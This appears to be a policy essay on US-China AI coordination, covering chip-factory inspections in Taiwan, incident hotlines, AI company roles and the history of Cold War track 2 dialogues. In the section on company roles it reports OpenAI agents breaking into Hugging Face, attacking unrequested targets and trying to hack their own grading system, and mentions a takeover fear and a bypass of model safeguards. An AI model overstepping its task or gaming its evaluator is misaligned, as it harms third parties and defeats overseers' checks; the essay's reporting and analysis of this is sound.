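Nuclear inspections in Taiwan are the closest precedent. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. In 1971 the UN gave that seat to Beijing, and the IAEA also recognised the Beijing government. Inspections in Taiwan continued under an agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States, which took effect in December 1971. The agency treats its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental, so it can inspect there without taking a position on the island's status.

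American leverage helped make the inspection agreement effective. The agreement alone did not end Taiwan's interest in a bomb, but Taiwan depended on the United States for nuclear technology and fuel, and for much of its security. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist working with American intelligence revealed secret weapons research, the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor.

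A similar agreement could cover TSMC's factories. Taiwan and the United States would sign it with the inspecting body, and TSMC would have strong reasons to comply because its main AI customers are American. Plan A would have both the United States and China send auditors to chip factories, but Taiwan would be unlikely to admit officials from Beijing. Inspectors from other countries could check production instead and give Washington and Beijing the same figures. Beijing might still object to the agreement's wording, but it would want the figures because it could not otherwise tell how many chips American companies were receiving.

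Taiwan could accept trade obligations through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which admits customs territories that run their own trade policy. Taiwan joined in 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". Together with other willing members, it could promise to sell AI chips only to registered buyers. But the WTO has no inspectors for chip factories, and adding a new agreement to its rules requires consensus among members, so it is better suited to supporting a verified limit than to running one.

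APEC demands less because its commitments are voluntary and it calls its members "economies", which avoids the question of statehood. Taiwan has taken part since 1991 under the name "Chinese Taipei". Officials from the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could use APEC to agree on a common format for chip registers. Each member would then have to make the format compulsory at home.

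National laws can also deal with Taiwan without settling its status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that under the November rule, designers of advanced chips can qualify as "authorized" if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries. The United States could include Taiwanese factories in its part of an AI agreement in much the same way, although China would then have to rely on American law.

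### Why incident notification needs fewer parties

A government can report an accident without showing anyone where its chips are. If an American developer's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, only the developer and an official in each government would have to pass on the warning. TSMC and the Netherlands would have no part in this, and Malaysia would be involved only if the agents were running in a data centre there, whose operator might have useful records.

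Earlier agreements on nuclear accidents show that an agreement can take effect with very few parties. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of any accident that could cause a nuclear weapon to explode, and they needed no other country's consent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed on a wider convention on early notification, which could enter into force once three states had accepted it. It entered into force that October, six months after the accident.

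The United States and China have likewise made more progress on warnings than on chips. They agreed on their incident channel in September, but their dispute over American chip restrictions was still unresolved in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They could agree on the channel without letting inspectors into their data centres.

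A missing party also does less damage to a notification agreement than to a verified limit. If India stayed out of a notification agreement, the United States and China would lose only the warnings India might have given. If it stayed out of a verified limit and had 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could repeat a very large training run within a month. Adding more states to a notification agreement would do little about accidents that companies conceal from their own governments, and a legal duty on developers to report them would help more.

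## What part should AI companies have?

A legal duty to report accidents works only if companies can find out what their systems have done, and they may be slow to do so. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government would have found it harder to trace the attack, because OpenAI held the records of what the agents had done.

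Companies also hold the models and employ many of the people who know how to test them. Governments have some expertise too. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, examines leading models before release, but it relies on developers for access. An agreement on AI safety therefore needs companies' help, which they could give as regulated parties, technical advisers to a delegation, signatories of parallel pledges or negotiators.

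### Four possible roles

As regulated parties, companies have no say in the agreement. Governments make the promises, then pass laws that make their companies keep them. Other states then know whom to hold responsible, and the law also covers companies that would never volunteer. Some companies want at least part of this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the government to be able to stop dangerous models.

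Two days later, the US government did stop one, though clumsily. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the government told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It withdrew both models. Two weeks after the order, the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5.

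Officials had used export controls, which are designed to keep goods from foreigners and are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe. A law written for that purpose would be better, but legislatures are slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Reporting deadlines matter too. California's 2025 frontier AI law gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, which would be far too slow for a hotline between Washington and Beijing.

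Companies would help a delegation as technical advisers, without deciding anything. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, observed that most participants in recent track 2 dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals. They wanted more scientists and industry experts, who could turn political arguments into technical problems. For example, an engineer might point out that a proposed definition of "incident" would cover thousands of harmless events a day. The American chemical industry gave this kind of help when governments were designing inspections of chemical plants.

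But a company adviser may recommend whatever rules the company already follows, and may learn useful things about its competitors. Kimmel wants governments to use companies' expertise but keep the decisions. A delegation could do this by bringing engineers from several rival companies, along with academics, and asking them to leave when the bargaining starts.

The UN Security Council already uses executives much like advisers. Its rules let it invite competent people to supply information. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to it on 23 September 2026. These speakers do not vote or draft anything, but they can influence which dangers the Council takes seriously.

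Companies in different countries can make parallel pledges, promising similar conduct without a treaty. They can do this quickly, and even while their governments are not talking. But a company can revise its pledge just as easily, and a foreign government has no right to check whether the company has kept it.

The case for letting companies negotiate is that they know which terms they can carry out, and would find it harder to reject rules they had helped to write. The International Labour Organization offers a precedent. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote separately on new conventions. But those employers' delegates represent thousands of businesses, and workers also vote. Only a handful of companies lead in frontier AI, so giving developers a vote would let a few executives help decide the rules for their own products.

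Companies also take their own positions on foreign policy. Anthropic has published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Decoder criticised Amodei's June essay for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies, closed off from autocracies by export controls. Anthropic's position is legitimate, but it is an awkward starting point for someone who has to find terms that Beijing will accept.

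Some informal negotiation happens anyway. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that industry figures were trying to persuade China not to publish the parameters of its most powerful models. Chinese officials remained sceptical. A company can make this argument, but it can't offer what Beijing would probably want in return, such as looser chip controls. Companies can usefully negotiate with each other about what they control, such as a common format for incident reports, and leave the rest to governments.

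### What companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. One signatory, Zhipu AI from mainland China, went further than its government, which had declined to sign the ministers' statement at the same summit.

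Compliance has been incomplete. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their policies, but xAI had only a draft by then. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies by the end of that year, and Zhipu was not one of them. The United States had put Zhipu on its trade blacklist a month before the deadline, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military, which Zhipu denied. The blacklisting is unlikely to have encouraged other Chinese companies to join international pledges.

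Companies can also weaken their published policies. In February 2026 Anthropic, without needing anyone's permission, dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Almost any company in a race could give the same reason, which suggests that the Seoul promise to stop is least reliable when competition is closest.

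In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, made their own commitments through an industry alliance closely linked to the industry ministry. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data, be more transparent and study the risks of frontier systems. Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies set no level of risk at which they would have to stop.

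The attack on Hugging Face led to a more ambitious proposal. In July, employees of frontier AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He pointed out that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

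He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
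3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of several rival companies had endorsed the general idea within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

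They had agreed on very few details. Berkowitz doubted whether they meant the same thing by "slow", and a company can let evaluators in without slowing down.

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and this limit is tight. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies advance at the Americans' old pace. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months. By then the Americans have made nine months of progress instead of 18, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. At three-quarters of the old pace, the lead would last 36 months, but the Americans would still gain nine months.

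Companies that slow down can't gain more time than their lead over China, however gradually they do it. After Mythos, some American officials put that lead at nine months to a year, La Nación reported, while others warned that China tends to catch up quickly. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so coordination among democracies would provide a year at best. It might provide more if Chinese developers depend on American progress, as Kokotajlo argues, but otherwise Amodei's plan requires China's participation.

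ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes one suggestion for what an international agreement could contain. The easiest measure to agree on would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Governments would need more from companies for each harder measure. They can prohibit a weapon without much help, but only a developer can show how much of its research its own models are doing.

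On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
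- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Its signatories accept that it may later make sense to turn the measures into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. It is unclear how a government would learn of a serious fault, since the auditors report to each company's own board.

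US officials and companies met on 3 December to set deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet by then too. The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). These dates at least let observers check whether the companies keep their word, but none of the signatories is Chinese, and the White House has announced no matching deadlines for companies in China.

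### How Mythos became a diplomatic problem

When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, it set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. More than 40 organisations had access by May. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and none was Chinese. Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services the year before, citing national security.

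Later in April, the Carnegie Endowment held a meeting on AI in Singapore, a type of exchange that 自由時報's *美中AI競爭升溫* (2026) describes as track 2. Outside the formal sessions, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff to give China access to Mythos. The company refused. La Nación reported that the request alarmed the White House's National Security Council. American officials were practically certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the exchange.

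Chinese officials argued that China needed such models to find weaknesses in its own critical infrastructure. Anthropic had a strong reason to refuse, because the same models could be used to find weaknesses to exploit. But China had reason to feel exposed, since former American officials told reporters that Washington expected its intelligence agencies to use the new model to get into sensitive Chinese networks. A private company's list of trusted partners thus affected the balance between two states.

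*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes a contradiction in Beijing's position: China promotes open AI to the world but privately fears one closed American model that it cannot use. According to *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster criticised Anthropic at the end of August. It demanded that, before any "substantive" discussion at the planned talks, the United States prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

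Beijing does not seem to have insisted on the condition, since the first session took place in September, before the White House accord. The accord would probably not have met the condition, because it calls for audits but imposes no rules. The quarrel over Anthropic made the preparations more hostile but did not prevent the talks.

Without giving China access to Mythos, Anthropic could have shared weaknesses that the model found in software used by Chinese hospitals or power companies, so that engineers there could repair them. MacCarthy and Schonander want access to American models kept off the agenda, and Triolo calls it "politically radioactive", but a list of weaknesses would not give China the means to find more. American intelligence agencies might still object because they may want to keep some of the weaknesses for themselves, and a company should not settle that dispute alone. Governments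 could start with weaknesses in open-source software, a topic that the former officials in Kimmel's poll thought feasible.

By mid-July, the US government had restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users, so Anthropic could not have changed its mind and given Chinese visitors access without permission. Chinese visitors who want access must now persuade the US government.

### Objections to giving companies a part

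Companies that help write rules may write them in their own favour, a risk known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal would look like "another bid for regulatory capture". The companies do have commercial motives. Both have been preparing to sell shares to the public, although Altman has postponed OpenAI's sale. Berkowitz also suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

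Companies can capture rules by making them so strict that smaller rivals can't comply, or so vague that they change nothing. Vagueness is the greater danger in the White House accord, because the signatories will develop its standards at their own meetings and each will hire its own auditor.

If companies were kept out, officials would either write rules without understanding the systems or get the same advice in private. Officials could instead let companies advise them and publish the advice, so that competitors and independent scientists can dispute it. They could also choose the auditors and fund them with a fee on companies. A company can make its advice more believable by accepting a burden before its rivals do. Anthropic did so when it agreed to admit evaluators, though that is a much smaller burden than slowing down.

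**Smaller and open-weight developers.** All six companies that signed the accord are large, so compliance would take a smaller share of their revenue than of a small company's. If audits and safety staff cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%. Open-weight developers also can't monitor copies of a model that other people run, so they could never satisfy a rule that requires monitoring after release.

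Governments can exempt companies whose models are too weak to be dangerous, but the exemption has to depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company. They can also test open-weight models before publication, when the developer can still change them. Governments should also consult open-weight developers, especially Chinese ones.

Competition law can make it illegal for rivals to agree to develop products more slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by accepting a court order against such cooperation. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging". ABC News reports that Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption from competition law before addressing safety.

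Competition law is unlikely to prevent each AI company from hiring evaluators, and companies can usually share methods of testing for dangerous behaviour if they leave out prices and product plans. An agreement between companies to limit the speed of development carries much more legal risk. The safest solution is for a government to set the limit by law, so that companies obey a rule instead of making a private agreement. The US Justice Department can also state in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but its answer would not bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities.

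**Ties between Chinese companies and the state.** A promise from a Chinese company may mean little if Beijing can overrule it, and its engineers may report everything to the government. The government does keep close control over Chinese AI companies. La Nación reports that it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of one of them, Manus, and told some start-ups not to accept American investment without approval.

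American companies still differ from Chinese ones, but less than they did. The US government also decides who may use Mythos 5, and both governments increasingly treat AI developers as national assets. American companies can still resist their government more openly. Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its technology, while no leading Chinese developer has publicly quarrelled with the Chinese army.

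Close state control could make it easier to regulate AI companies, because a government that can block a sale can also enforce a limit on training, though outsiders can't easily tell whether it is doing so. State control is a bigger problem for pledges and negotiations in which companies are supposed to speak for themselves. A pledge signed by both DeepSeek and OpenAI would need each government's public consent, and each side would need some way to check that the other's company was keeping it.

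## How do track 2 dialogues influence governments, and how well did they work in the past?

Experts at a track 2 meeting can influence their governments only by changing what those governments know and which options they take seriously. Unlike a company that signs a pledge about its own conduct, the experts can't commit anyone, because they control neither laboratories nor weapons. During the Cold War this influence sometimes worked, mostly when a scientist could speak to the people in charge after returning home.

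### From the meeting to the government

Peter Jones, a Canadian scholar who runs track 2 dialogues, describes how they usually work in *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015). Influential people from each side meet repeatedly in a small group, often with an impartial convener. They set aside their governments' positions, discuss what causes the dispute and look for solutions that officials could not propose.

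They can do this because governments can deny any connection with the meeting. Israeli law once banned citizens from meeting anyone affiliated with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), so influential Israelis and Palestinians made their first contacts through track 2. If a retired general suggests a concession at such a meeting, his government can see how the other side reacts, and can disown him if the press finds out.

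Experts can also give governments a common vocabulary. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that a community of American experts played a key role in creating the shared understanding of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, so their expectations depended on the theories and models these experts supplied. The experts belonged to several factions that agreed on enough to oppose their rivals, so a group can apparently be influential without agreeing on everything.

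Personal relationships may survive a crisis that stops official talks. *Track 2 Diplomacy* (Job, 2003) notes that Asia's regional dialogues bring people from different countries together regardless of how well their governments get along, and that participants often use them to open back-door channels. In an emergency, though, such a relationship helps little unless both people can reach a government official.

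Track 2 results reach governments when participants pass on ideas or take official jobs. Jones reports in Global Brief that some of those who worked on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had earlier taken part in track 2 talks on the subject. He doubts those talks caused the deal, but is certain they made the negotiators more familiar with each other's concerns.

Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist who organised workshops for Israelis and Palestinians, saw a difficulty in this last step. In *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, he and Cohen suggest that the conditions for changing participants' minds may conflict with those for changing policy. For example, people without official duties may find it easier to reconsider their views, but ministers have less reason to listen to them. And if a participant comes home with very different opinions, colleagues may suspect that the other side has won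 them over.

Many organisers have given little thought to how their dialogues will influence policy. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, identified 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from the early 1990s to 2004, including grassroots ones. In 38 of them, professionals or other influential people worked towards a specific result, such as proposals for the negotiators. Most of the organisers whom Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed took care to invite influential people, but had only vague ideas about how those people would change policy. But one Israeli group that had held a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David talks of 2000, and the mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations.

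Those talks failed anyway. The earlier 1993 Oslo accord, track 2's main success in this conflict, grew out of unofficial meetings in Norway between Israeli academics and PLO affiliates. Demirdöğen's *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* also credits Kelman's workshops with influencing the period before the Oslo negotiations. Yet the peace process collapsed within a decade. Unofficial talks can help leaders reach an agreement without giving them the domestic support they need to keep it.

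### Pugwash and the test ban

The best-known Cold War dialogue, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning of the dangers of nuclear war. Before the conferences, American and Soviet scientists had almost no opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons with each other.

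In *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 study of Pugwash and similar networks, Evangelista argues that these networks influenced Soviet policy. Both governments nevertheless tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, according to a *Physics Today* review of the book.

The scientists' main contribution to the test ban negotiations concerned verification. Seismometers outside the Soviet Union could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government feared inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", in both countries to reduce the need for inspections. In December, Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections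 a year.

The black-box idea went from a conference to a letter between heads of government in about three months. It narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. The United States wanted at least seven inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests.

Informal remarks are also easy to misread, as happened in the argument over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told a Soviet official that two to four inspections would be enough, but the American denied saying this. Both men were officials, and an unofficial conversation leaves even more room for this kind of mistake.

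George Shultz, in his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, recalls having this worry as US Secretary of State in the 1980s. More than once, he let a foreign government know that the United States had nothing to do with a particular track 2 initiative. After leaving office, he took part in some dialogues and came to value them for dealing with subjects that official diplomacy could not approach.

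### How an argument about missile defence reached Moscow

Pugwash's most important claim to influence concerns the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their entire territories against missiles. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In the early 1960s, many Soviet scientists saw no danger in missile defence, but some American scientists thought it dangerous for two reasons. If one country built defences, the other would build more warheads, because that was the cheapest way to overwhelm them. Defences could also make it tempting to attack first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and can intercept 200. If one side attacks and destroys 800 of its rival's warheads, it can intercept the remaining 200, which would otherwise hit it in retaliation.

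Evangelista traces how this argument travelled from the American scientists to the Soviet leadership. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of it. Two Americans who saw him before and after further informal meetings with American scientists thought the meetings had made him more sympathetic. Soviet participants had ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the prime minister and the officials responsible for arms control, and Evangelista offers evidence that they used these ties to pass on their concerns at key moments.

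The evidence is best for the early steps. At the Pugwash conferences, the Americans could explain why missile defence was bad for the Soviet Union, whereas American journals mostly discussed American interests. The Americans had worked out this argument beforehand, and the conferences spread it. Some Soviet critics of missile defence who never attended reached similar conclusions by reading and thinking about the issue themselves.

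It is much less clear that the scientists changed the leaders' decision. As late as June 1967, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the Americans put it to him at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Three months later the United States announced a missile defence system of its own, which gave Moscow a simpler reason to want limits. Soviet leaders may also have wanted to save money.

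Confidence in such a story should fall with every step. If there is a 90% chance that Pugwash persuaded the Soviet scientists, an 80% chance that they then told the leaders, and a 50% chance that this affected the decision, the chance that Pugwash helped to produce the treaty is 36% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). These figures are only illustrative, but even a one-in-three chance of contributing to a major treaty would justify the modest cost of the conferences.

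### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests, but the Reagan administration refused to do the same. American opponents of a test ban had long claimed that the Soviet Union could hide underground explosions. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how scientists tried to answer that claim.

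That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov proposed a non-governmental laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, suggested that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences jointly run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Despite that remark in Copenhagen, Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, asked for his government's permission, got it over a weekend, and signed the agreement.

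American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site. They chose instruments that record higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use, because small explosions stand out more clearly at those frequencies. In 1979 a Norwegian array had used high frequencies to detect a Soviet test of only half a kiloton. Soviet seismologists went to Nevada two years after the Americans reached Kazakhstan.

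The project had its main effect in Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have stopped American nuclear tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. A congressional staff member who had attended a Moscow workshop worked on the measure. The Senate took six more years to agree to a halt, which became law in October 1992 together with a requirement to negotiate a complete ban.

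Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events, so they may overstate how much the events mattered. The House voted a month after the seismologists arrived, so the visit plausibly had some influence on the vote. The stations probably mattered less to the 1992 law, because the Soviet Union no longer existed by then.

A later workshop, held in Washington in October 1991, is a clearer example of influence. There, Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, and suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as reactor fuel. The two governments later made such a deal. Between 1993 and 2013, 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads provided roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power plants, and the sales brought in about $17 billion. It helped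 that Neff was offering money to a country in a deep economic depression.

Governments did not adopt other ideas that were technically sound. A joint group of American and Soviet scientists worked out how to verify that a country had dismantled its warheads without being too intrusive. The US Department of Energy did not refute the method, but questioned its value while the size of the Soviet stockpile was uncertain. The group also developed a way to use trace elements in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had produced. An American national laboratory confirmed that this method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

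### Dialogues with less to show

The Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960, brought together Americans and Soviets from a wider range of professions than Pugwash did. Jones writes in Global Brief that ideas from both ended up in numerous agreements, but he does not trace any particular Dartmouth idea to an agreement. Dartmouth's influence is easier to see in its participants' careers. In the 1980s Yevgeny Primakov co-chaired its group on regional conflicts with Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat, and in 1996 Primakov became Russia's foreign minister.

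The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of research institutes founded in the 1990s, achieved less than its supporters had hoped. *The Autonomy Dilemma of Track 2 Diplomacy in Southeast Asia* (Kraft, 2000) explains that one of CSCAP's main purposes was to discuss security with China, including the dispute over Taiwan. China agreed to join only if the council never discussed Taiwan and admitted no Taiwanese committee. The other members accepted, so the council lost much of its advantage over official talks.

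The council still did some useful work. One of its groups helped break a deadlock over how to define preventive diplomacy, and another wrote memoranda on conduct at sea. *Evaluating Track II Approaches to Security Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* (Simon, 2001) found some support for the view that experts can help with innovation, early warning and consensus building. Supporters consider the habit of dialogue the council's main achievement. That may be a real achievement, but it is hard to tell whether the habit prevents conflict or only produces regular meetings.

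### The autonomy dilemma

Every organiser faces a choice that Kraft calls the "autonomy dilemma". Participants close to power can carry results further, but they speak less freely. In 1997 some members of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian institutes, drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other members objected that it would interfere in Cambodia's internal affairs. The draft reached several foreign ministers, but the network never published it.

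An active CSCAP participant told Job that officials who start with "this is my personal view" almost always give their government's official position, and that it causes some confusion when one doesn't.

Retired officials can offer both influence and some independence, because they know how their governments work, may still be able to reach ministers, and no longer have to defend every policy. But there are few of them, and they often think alike. Organisers can add independent scientists, though the scientists may then depend on the retired officials to get anyone to listen. Track 2 institutions also depend on governments for money. Job found that those in virtually every Asia-Pacific country needed government funding.

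### Were Soviet participants too close to their state?

According to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), Soviet members of Pugwash were more closely connected to their government than the Americans were. The Soviets needed official permission to travel, and criticising Soviet policy in front of foreigners could have ended their careers. The Americans therefore could not always tell whether they were hearing a Soviet scientist's own opinion.

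These ties probably helped get ideas into policy. A few people at the top made Soviet decisions, so one scientist they trusted could have great influence. Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. This helps explain how he got approval in a weekend for American instruments near a nuclear test site, while American supporters of a test moratorium spent six years winning over the Senate. But Velikhov might have achieved nothing with this access if Gorbachev had not wanted to stop testing.

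Close ties to the state did not always stop Soviet participants from disagreeing at home. In the 1980s Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies that advised against copying Ronald Reagan's planned space-based missile defence, although a senior figure in the Soviet missile industry had proposed something similar. The ties were a bigger problem when the two sides needed to criticise existing policy together. Overall, they seem to have made the talks more useful for persuading Moscow but less useful for learning what independent Soviet experts thought. Dialogues on AI may face the same trade-off with Chinese participants.

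### Would governments have acted anyway?

Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* calls evaluation a particularly difficult area for the field. One reason is that governments tend to allow unofficial talks, and to use their results, when they already want better relations, which makes it hard to tell how much the talks themselves contributed. The same problem affects evaluations of inclusion in peace negotiations.

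Participants also have reasons to overstate their influence. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, credited the conferences with proposals behind six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. He made this claim in a draft report to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which had an interest in hearing that its delegations had been useful. Politicians have reason to understate that influence, since few like to admit that their best idea came from someone else. Shultz also observes that good track 2 work is often quiet while bad work becomes notorious, so the public record may leave out some successes.

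Archival research has settled only part of this question. Evangelista said in an interview that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy). In a later forum published by ISSF, he wrote that newer research gave a much richer account of the Soviet Pugwash group than he had been able to give.

The evidence of influence is most convincing when participants proposed something specific and someone can show who took it to the government. Neff's uranium deal meets this standard best, and the black boxes come close. The ABM Treaty was more important than either, but Pugwash's part in it is less certain. A dialogue can also help by bringing a decision forward. If Pugwash hastened the ABM Treaty by even a year, it may have spared both countries some of the cost of building defences and the warheads to overwhelm them.

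Long delays also make it harder to judge whether track 2 dialogues worked. Scientists proposed seismic stations on Soviet territory in 1962, and a year later the proposal would have looked like a failure. But the NRDC helped to install some stations there in 1986, and the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty now includes stations in Russia.

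## What have track 2 dialogues on AI achieved?

Unofficial dialogues on AI between American and Chinese experts have so far clarified terms, worked through some practical problems and perhaps helped put AI on the agenda of two presidents. Nobody has shown that any of them changed a government's decision. The oldest date from about 2018, so it is too early to look for treaties they contributed to.

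Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counted eight track 1.5 and track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024 (*The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). Only two were mainly about the safety of the most advanced models. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Kimmel cites a later Concordia AI count of twelve, which may come from the 2026 edition of the survey, announced in July in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. If both counts used the same criteria, the number grew by half in about two years.

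### The main dialogues

| Dialogue | Organisers | Participants | Subject | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua, from about 2019 | The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Experts on security and technology | AI in national security | A glossary, in instalments |
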